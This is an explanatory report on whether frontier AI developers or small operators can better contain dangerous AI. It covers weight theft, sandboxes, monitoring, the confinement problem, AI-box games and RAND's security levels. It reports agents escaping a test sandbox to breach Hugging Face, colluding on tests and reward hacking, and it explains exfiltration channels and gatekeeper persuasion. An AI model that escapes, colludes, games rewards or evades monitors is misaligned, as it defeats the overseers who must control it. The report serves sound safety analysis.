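# Can frontier AI developers contain dangerous AI systems better than individuals or small groups?

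## What containment means, and what is being compared

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system inside limits that its operator sets. It covers who can get hold of the system, what people can do with it, and what it does on its own. Containment was mostly a subject for thought experiments for a long time, but it became an engineering problem as AI systems got better at writing software, finding security flaws and working for hours unsupervised. In July 2026, systems that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident showed that even a company of OpenAI's size could lose control of its systems, and it renewed an argument about who should hold such systems at all and whether one person or a small group would be any worse at containing them.

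### Models, weights and agents

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are stored as files of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is useful. Training is very expensive and running the finished model is cheap, and much of the security problem follows from that gap. The American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training. Besides computers, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together), and RAND thought it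 might be possible to infer that from the weights.

The owner also cannot get a stolen copy back. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice, and the copy runs on machines that the owner cannot see or switch off. A company can close a customer's account or shut down its own servers, but neither step affects the stolen copy. By the time RAND wrote, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their day had already leaked irreversibly. Some companies also publish weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are just as hard to recall. CFG's *Beyond the binary* warns that others can retrain them to get around their built-in safeguards.

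An agent is a model that can use tools. It runs code, browses the web or sends messages, takes in the results and goes on to the next step, perhaps hundreds of times in a row. When an agent goes wrong, it has already taken an action, whereas a person can still ignore bad text from a chatbot.

### Three tasks

Containment involves stopping people from misusing a model, stopping people from stealing it, and stopping the model from escaping or taking other unauthorised actions by itself. Developers' documents tend to list only two of these at a time. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it distinguished deployment measures, which stop people from misusing the model to make weapons of mass destruction, from security controls, which stop people from stealing the weights. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used "containment measures"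 to mean protections against theft of a model and against a model escaping while the company itself is using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on a model with very strong hacking abilities, lists malicious use by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

Together, the lists give three tasks: protecting the weights from theft, controlling who may use the model and for what, and limiting what the model itself does. Protecting the weights is ordinary computer security applied to an unusually valuable file. In controlling use, the adversary is typically a person with an account who wants something the model should refuse. In limiting the model's own actions, there may be no human adversary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

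Deployment protections depend on the security of the model's weights more than the reverse. Anthropic guards the weights because a thief could run the model without any of those protections, so even excellent filters won't restrain a thief who has the weights. A customer who tricks a filter gets some forbidden answers but not the model itself.

### The basic tools

Access control limits who may open what. Most people who work with a model need to use it but don't need its weights, so a company can give them an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to weights, so that one dishonest or hacked employee is not enough to obtain them. This requirement is one of more than 100 controls that the company had in place in 2025.

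Another of them relies on the size of the file. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. In a made-up example, copying out two terabytes at ten megabytes a second would take about 55 hours, which would give security staff time to notice the odd traffic and block it. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

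The main tool for containing a model's own actions is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. The isolation is digital rather than physical, and its weak point is outbound access, meaning any route by which the program can send data out or reach outside systems. OpenAI's sandbox in July had one such route, to an internal service for downloading approved software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that an environment with that connection was not truly sealed (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth 2026). Khlaaf once audited systems of the kind that run inside nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect systems from the internet (an "air gap"). AI companies can't do that with a product they sell online, but they can come much closer with a model still in training, and OpenAI has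 since taken its frontier training off the internet.

Containment also involves monitoring, which means that people or software read the logs of what a program did soon enough to act. Agents produce far too much for people to read, so developers use other software. The system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) first runs lightweight detectors on every token, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing power. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also has a central switch that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds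 of the order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Developers combine several tools because they don't trust any single one, a practice known as defence in depth. If the layers fail independently, an attack that gets through each of two layers one time in ten gets through both one time in a hundred. But if several layers share a service, a failure in that service can make them all fail at once. OpenAI's changes after July include removing vulnerable shared services and arranging its networks so that one compromised part does not by itself give access to the internet.

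### The two kinds of operator

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable models. A small operator is an individual or small group that runs a capable model on its own equipment or on rented servers. Someone who uses ChatGPT is not a small operator, because OpenAI still contains the model.

In practice, a small operator nearly always runs an open-weight model, so it has little to protect from theft. As RAND pointed out, securing a particular copy serves no purpose once the model is public. The operator is often also the only user, which leaves no one else to control. Small operators and frontier developers therefore face the same job only in limiting the model's own actions. For theft and misuse, the main question is whether the weights should be widely available at all. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight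 models, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

### Four measures

Four measures make it possible to compare cases as different as a stolen file and a runaway agent.

The obvious measure to start with is how often containment fails, out of a stated number of attempts. The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, from a panel that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a filter that stops 93% of attempts would still let through about half of the attackers who try ten times. The failure rate also depends on what testers count. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets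 in 56% of trials modelled on the July test, while the newer Astra never did. OpenAI built this test itself and ran it with safeguards switched off, and the figures count how often the models tried to reach those targets, whether or not they succeeded.

Detection time is how long the operator takes to discover a failure. Even within one company, it can range from minutes to weeks. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks that agents had begun colluding on tests in the spring of 2026. In September, when an agent in training made unauthorised contact with an outside service, the monitor detected it within 15 minutes, though stopping the job took two and a half hours.

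Reach is how much the failure affected, such as one machine, a company's internal network or somebody else's systems. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. An operator can stop an agent, change the passwords and rebuild the servers, but can't undo a leak of model weights or other people's private data. A count of failures can therefore mislead, because a dozen escapes that the operator catches within the hour may matter less than one theft.

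All four measures depend on what operators disclose. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach did not meet that threshold, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. These laws do not cover small operators, and a small operator who keeps no logs may never learn that anything went wrong.

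### Why size cuts both ways

A frontier developer has more people, money and expertise than an individual or small group. After July, OpenAI could stop part of its training for two weeks, rebuild its research environment and bring in the security firm CrowdStrike, none of which a person running a model at home could do.

Developers also have the harder containment problem, partly because they work with more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a small operator today runs models roughly as capable as those developers were struggling to control some months ago. Developers also handle models in their least safe state. During research a model may not yet have had its safety training, and a capability evaluation, which tests the most that a model can do, often requires switching safeguards off.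 The July agents were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the failure came from a kind of work that small operators seldom do.

Scale adds to the exposure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November 2026 document that 日本時事新聞 summarised, gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. More staff means more insiders, people with legitimate access who could abuse it. Valuable models also attract more capable thieves, whereas a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to bother with a hobbyist's copy of a model that anyone can download. RAND thought that AI companies had to plan for top-priority operations by nation-states, but Anthropic designed its 2025 protections mainly against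 attackers without a state behind them and listed sophisticated insiders among the things still to work on.

There are only a handful of frontier developers but many small operators. Even if each small operator is less likely to cause harm than a frontier developer, small operators could cause more harm in total, so comparing one developer with one operator can give a different answer from comparing the two groups.

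### Who holds which view

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, makes the plainest case for careful developers as custodians. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the aim as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI. This argument ranks careful companies above careless ones but says little about how companies compare with individuals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that good work will bring a good outcome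 without arguing for it. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). A responsible custodian would do this, but the delay also means that Anthropic did not think its existing safeguards were good enough for the next model.

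People who want weights to be widely available worry more about a few firms holding a technology that nobody else can examine or match. CFG, which rejects a straight choice between open and closed, credits open weights with enabling research and broadening access. OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, makes other parts of the case. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. In an April 2026 plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would not stay with a few American companies for long, and argued for getting defensive tools to trusted users. None of this is a call to publish weights. If capabilities spread anyway, withholding weights delays this by only months, but defenders can use that time to repair software. A company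 can also reverse a mistaken decision to withhold weights, but not a mistaken decision to publish them.

A third group doubts that anyone can contain such systems yet. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July breach with two other researchers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motivations, will keep looking for holes. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project has similar doubts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence is more than a year or two away, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.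 Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop superintelligent AI first. OpenAI partly agrees with the doubters. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it describes safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

If the July sandbox failed because it was never properly sealed, as Khlaaf's criticism suggests, then the breach is better evidence of technology companies' habits than of the limits of containment, and stricter engineering would help a lot. Cotra argues that stricter engineering has to keep containing agents that improve every few months. Both can be right about July, but they give different reasons to trust or distrust a large developer with the next model.

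## The confinement problem and the AI-box experiments

Stricter engineering can make containment fail less often. Whether anyone could guarantee containment is an older question. Computer scientists were working on a version of it by 1973, when they worried that purchased software would pass a customer's data to the software's owner.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, as when a company feeds its salary records into a payroll program. The program is confined if, while it runs, it can't send information to any program except the one that called it. Confinement still succeeds if the program crashes while trying to leak something.

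Confinement is hard because information can get out in many ways. Lampson sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For instance, a program affects how busy the computer is, and other programs on the same computer can detect this. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds power consumption to the list.

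An operator could confine a program by forbidding it to call any other program, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even ordinary reading and writing involve the operating system. A weaker rule is that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. Under this rule, the download service that OpenAI's July sandbox could reach needed the same scrutiny as the sandbox itself. The operating system has to be trusted, and it deserves trust only if it blocks every channel through which the program could leak information. Lampson thought such a system could be written, but doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

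Closing the known channels can also slow the system. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels slows the system unreasonably. As an easier alternative, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and capping its rate. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data work on the same principle. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. Slow covert channels are therefore nearly useless for stealing weights, but they could still carry a short secret or a signal between two agents.

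### Putting an AI in a box

Lampson's program leaked information to a human owner. A capable AI system might try to escape for its own reasons, and it might also try to manipulate the people who run it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and somebody has to read them. An operator could restrict the answers to a few multiple-choice options, but this would make the system much less useful and much harder to study.

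That last objection comes from *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), in which Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy sought containment that working developers would tolerate. They imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, learning to maximize its score in Super Mario Brothers. It would treat bugs in the game as just another part of its world. After gaining points from those bugs, it might look for others in the software that runs the game, and then in the server underneath. It could do all this to raise its score, without any hostility to people. Babcock and colleagues also expected that many systems that know they are being tested would try to pass, and to take control of the test environment if they could. Developers test a model to learn whether it is dangerous, so they have to run the test before they know whether running it is safe.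 OpenAI was in this position in July 2026.

Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container. It should block unintended inputs and outputs, keep logs where the AI can't alter them, and support automatic checks that shut the AI down. Developers should also be able to repeat any run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. An air gap helps only with the first requirement, and imperfectly, since developers may create connections themselves to get around technical problems. In 2016 no available software met all six, though Babcock and colleagues believed that a team could build such a container mostly from existing parts.

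Babcock and colleagues also graded containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or convenience, and heavy ones severely hamper the work. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016 but probably not for AI that can improve itself. A hobbyist can usually manage only the light ones. A frontier developer can pay for heavy ones but won't necessarily use them, because a rival that skips them will move faster. Babcock and colleagues thought the measures available at the time were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt.

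### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no budget would be enough. By superintelligence they mean an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take every possible program and input and always answer correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. They show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would be exactly such a procedure:

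1. Suppose the detector exists. Call it Harm(R, D). For every program R and every input D, it gives a correct answer, in finite time, to whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can harm nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
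4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The authors then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They argue that predicting what it will do is therefore as hard as predicting what arbitrary programs will do. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem. The Max Planck Society, the German research organisation where two of them worked, publicised the result under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

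The proof is valid, but it doesn't support that headline. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns procedures that must work on every program. An engineer can still verify a particular program, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this, writing that in the best case the error rate would be arbitrarily small but still above zero. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks boxing powerful AI is unlikely to succeed, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that their proof covers only arbitrary programs.

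Their definition of containment is also stricter than an operator needs. It requires a control that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one. A cautious operator can drop the second requirement and refuse to run anything it can't show to be safe. This policy would block many harmless programs, perhaps nearly all the useful ones, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Time limits also get around the halting problem. No method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but an operator can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour.

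The assumption about superintelligent machines is more open to dispute. CSER replies that engineers could in principle build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because writing and running code has become much of what people use agents for. Alfonseca and colleagues had also anticipated it, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted to the narrow kinds of program that existing methods can verify.

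A better reply is that an operator can limit what a program can reach without predicting what it will do. A properly built sandbox blocks forbidden connections whatever the program inside is computing. The operator then has to verify the software that enforces the limits, which can be far smaller and simpler than the AI. Sandboxing helps less once people let the AI act in the world, because even permitted actions can have bad results. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and this is a bigger problem for operators than undecidability.

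### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires, usually with a computer checking the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs on a machine can access. The project has proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification requires and, in some configurations, that one application can't change another's data, block its access to resources or read its information without permission. The verified code is about 10,000 lines long, and the project reports no functional defects in it since finishing the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in parts that the proofs don't cover, including start-up code and support for several processor cores.

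This record counters the claim that nobody can guarantee anything about a complex program. But the guarantee depends on conditions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as specified, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code must also be correct, but the current proof doesn't cover them. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, so one of Lampson's covert channels remains open.

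The proofs also hold only if devices with direct access to memory behave properly. This condition matters more for AI because the graphics processors that run most AI models are such devices. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that these processors had highly complex firmware and lacked the protections built into ordinary processors. An operator who ran a model on top of seL4 would also have to verify the graphics processors' driver software for the proofs to apply.

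The operator also has to set the permissions correctly. seL4 can enforce a rule that a program may contact only one outside service, but if that service is vulnerable, the kernel will still let the traffic through. Containers, the lighter sandboxes whose escape rates researchers have since measured, lack comparable proofs. seL4 is open source, so a hobbyist gets the same kernel and proofs as a large company, but the company is more likely to have staff who can verify a driver or spot a bad permission.

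### The AI-box experiments

Even with a flawless kernel, somebody would still have the authority to open the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a superhuman AI would persuade that person to open it. People told him they couldn't imagine any argument that would make them do it, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

The two players met in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and would receive a small payment for keeping it in. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, put up $10 against Nathan Russell in March and $20 against David McFadzean in July. Both let him out. He later wrote down a fuller set of rules, which he said he had followed in both games. The player acting as the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper chooses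 it, not if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the words.

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. Even if those games were a fair sample, they would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a fair sample, because the first two gatekeepers said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* also lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself, set no time limit, and got out in many games but not all. *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* describes a later player's loss with a new strategy.

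Outsiders can't check how Yudkowsky won any of his games, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading the conversation and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. When one sceptic asked on a mailing list what such games would prove, Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and has to announce the release. These conditions give some protection against a false claim of victory, but they don't show whether the winning argument would work on a trained employee with far more at stake. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

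The games do show that some people who were sure they would refuse gave in to another human within an evening. A real AI could have months and be much more persuasive. But a real gatekeeper could walk away, ask for help or switch the machine off, all of which the rules forbade during the minimum time.

The rules also required a single gatekeeper with sole power to release the AI, who could not consult friends during the game. This setup resembles a person running a model alone much more than it resembles a company. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers only as an idea for future tests, so his games provide no evidence about how a group would do. Simple arithmetic suggests that a group's performance would depend on how it shares the power to release the AI. Suppose that an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one person, which was Yudkowsky's own success rate, and that each person decides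 independently. With three gatekeepers, the AI gets out about 22% of the time if all of them must agree to release it, but about 94% of the time if any one of them can, which is worse than the 60% for a lone gatekeeper.

Colleagues aren't really independent, because an argument that works on one may work on the next, and someone who has been persuaded can start arguing the AI's case. But a colleague may also notice that something is wrong and raise the alarm. Yudkowsky remarked that where security is lax, an AI could get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. A large company has more people in that position than a small one. Two-person approval of the kind Anthropic uses protects against this only if the computers enforce it and no employee can get around it alone. A person working alone can't use two-person approval, but a group of three can set it up with very little effort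 or expense.

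## RAND's five security levels and how developers measure against them

Two-person approval is one of dozens of measures that a developer might use to protect a model's weights. How many it needs depends on who might try to steal them. Protection that stops an amateur hacker won't stop a foreign intelligence service, so a company's claim to have strong security means little unless the company says which attackers it can stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND proposed a five-level scale for such claims. Google DeepMind, writers of technical standards and some of the industry's critics have used it since.

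### Attackers and their routes

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on their resources and skill. OC1 covers amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the routine work of leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year, and OC5 covers the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

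RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. A thief might run unauthorised code on the company's machines, use stolen passwords, break the access-control system, or bypass it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Some methods apply only to AI, such as training a new model on the old one's answers until it behaves much the same. The rest involve getting into hard-to-reach networks, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods.

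For each route, experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attackers closer to the weights, even if they didn't obtain them. RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1. On eight of the routes, only OC4 or OC5 attackers scored above 1, so a company could be well defended against criminals without having done anything about those eight.

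All of this rests on expert judgement. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* states that 14 of the 32 people RAND interviewed were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and that Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of a security firm. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND warned that its scores may be too low for states, since most of their operations never become public.

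### What each level adds

Each security level should stop the class of attacker with the same number, and it includes every measure from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and random attacks | Multifactor login, which needs more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops |
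| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storing weights on a completely isolated network |

The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, applied everywhere without gaps. At SL3, the company must assume the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee, so it reduces the number of ways to reach the weights and puts two independent layers of security around them. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. From SL4 upwards, the company also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and accepts a real loss of speed and convenience. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other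 levels, saying only that someone could "plausibly" claim such a system stops most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts were also divided over the limits on outgoing data that Anthropic now relies on. Supporters considered them extremely useful and cheap, while critics thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

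RAND's scale measures only the protection of weights. It doesn't cover misuse by customers or the theft of know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The scale also doesn't directly measure how well a company limits what its models do. Better security for weights should help with that, because many of the same barriers also block a model trying to get out. But a company could score well on the scale and still leave a test environment connected to the internet.

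### A draft standard for SL5

RAND said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning the top level into something engineers could build. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centres. Their first draft, version 0.1, has 43 controls in 10 families. It builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

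The target is to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which are hard to change quickly. A company can't shield a finished data centre against radio leaks at short notice. Chip makers have to design security features into a processor before manufacture, and influencing their plans takes years. Vetting staff for the most sensitive jobs requires an organisation that most companies don't have. The draft leaves out most of the other controls that SL5 needs because they can be added later.

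Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design puts the whole development network behind an air gap. The machines that need direct access to weights sit inside that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware limits the data going out as a last barrier. The rooms have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and two cleared people must be present at all times. Shielding around the racks cuts escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

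Under these rules, developers would have to move data too large for the cap by encrypted disk, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The design also suits a model kept for a company's own research better than one sold online. In an earlier talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5.

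A single company can't solve some of the remaining problems. Private employers can't investigate staff as thoroughly as a government can. Nvidia's Blackwell chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether that would give outsiders any real assurance.

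Defending at SL5 could cost far more than attacking. In 2025, IFP, an American think tank, proposed government-owned SL5 data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars, though some of that money would presumably buy computing capacity that developers need anyway. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. Ladish doubted that commercial incentives would take any company past SL3 or perhaps SL4, because rivals could skip the expense.

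### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. IFP objected that SL2 isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. By RAND's definitions, a model that DeepMind judged capable of helping someone kill large numbers of people could therefore lack reliable protection against a single disgruntled employee. DeepMind argues that much of the benefit of strict security depends on other developers adopting it too.

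OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is harder to place on RAND's scale because neither of the two thresholds in its April 2025 version, High and Critical, corresponds to a RAND level. IFP complained that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. At the Critical threshold, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards and security would be sufficient. The problem with such a rule is that the company that wants to continue also writes the standard it has to meet. In early September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

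RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic's 2025 standards left protection against sophisticated insiders for later, so by its own description the company fell short of SL3. Yet it already had two-person approval, which RAND places at SL3, and limits on outgoing data, which resemble an SL4 measure. RAND warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one open route.

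### Anthropic's hardening from April 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) is probably the fullest account any developer has given of a security overhaul. In early April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company was using autonomous agents on a scale its existing access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. It was also adding computers and services faster than a security team of fixed capacity could protect them.

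Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also retired shared internal services and old configurations, tightened the isolation of its workloads, and installed more monitoring on individual machines.

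About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Several of these changes match RAND's recommendations. SL3 focuses mainly on reducing the number of accounts with access and the number of ways in. But blocking outbound traffic by default is a fairly basic precaution, and the change implies that at least some of Anthropic's clusters lacked this protection before April 2026. By then Anthropic was one of the leading developers, and its security team, by Ladish's account, had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

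A second effort that April dealt with how the models behave. Anthropic trains them partly in artificial environments where they earn rewards for completing tasks, and it had been producing these environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after fixing them.

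To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment exaggerates the danger, since real training mixes bad environments with many good ones. But it still supports treating faulty training as a containment problem, because a model that has learned to cheat is more likely to try to break out of its sandbox.

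The overhaul left a serious gap because it missed capability evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran for Anthropic. For most of these tests, the company only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. In July it disclosed three incidents in which models had reached real computer systems from an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment. Anthropic maintained that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, which is true in the sense that nobody broke into the company. But it conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several.

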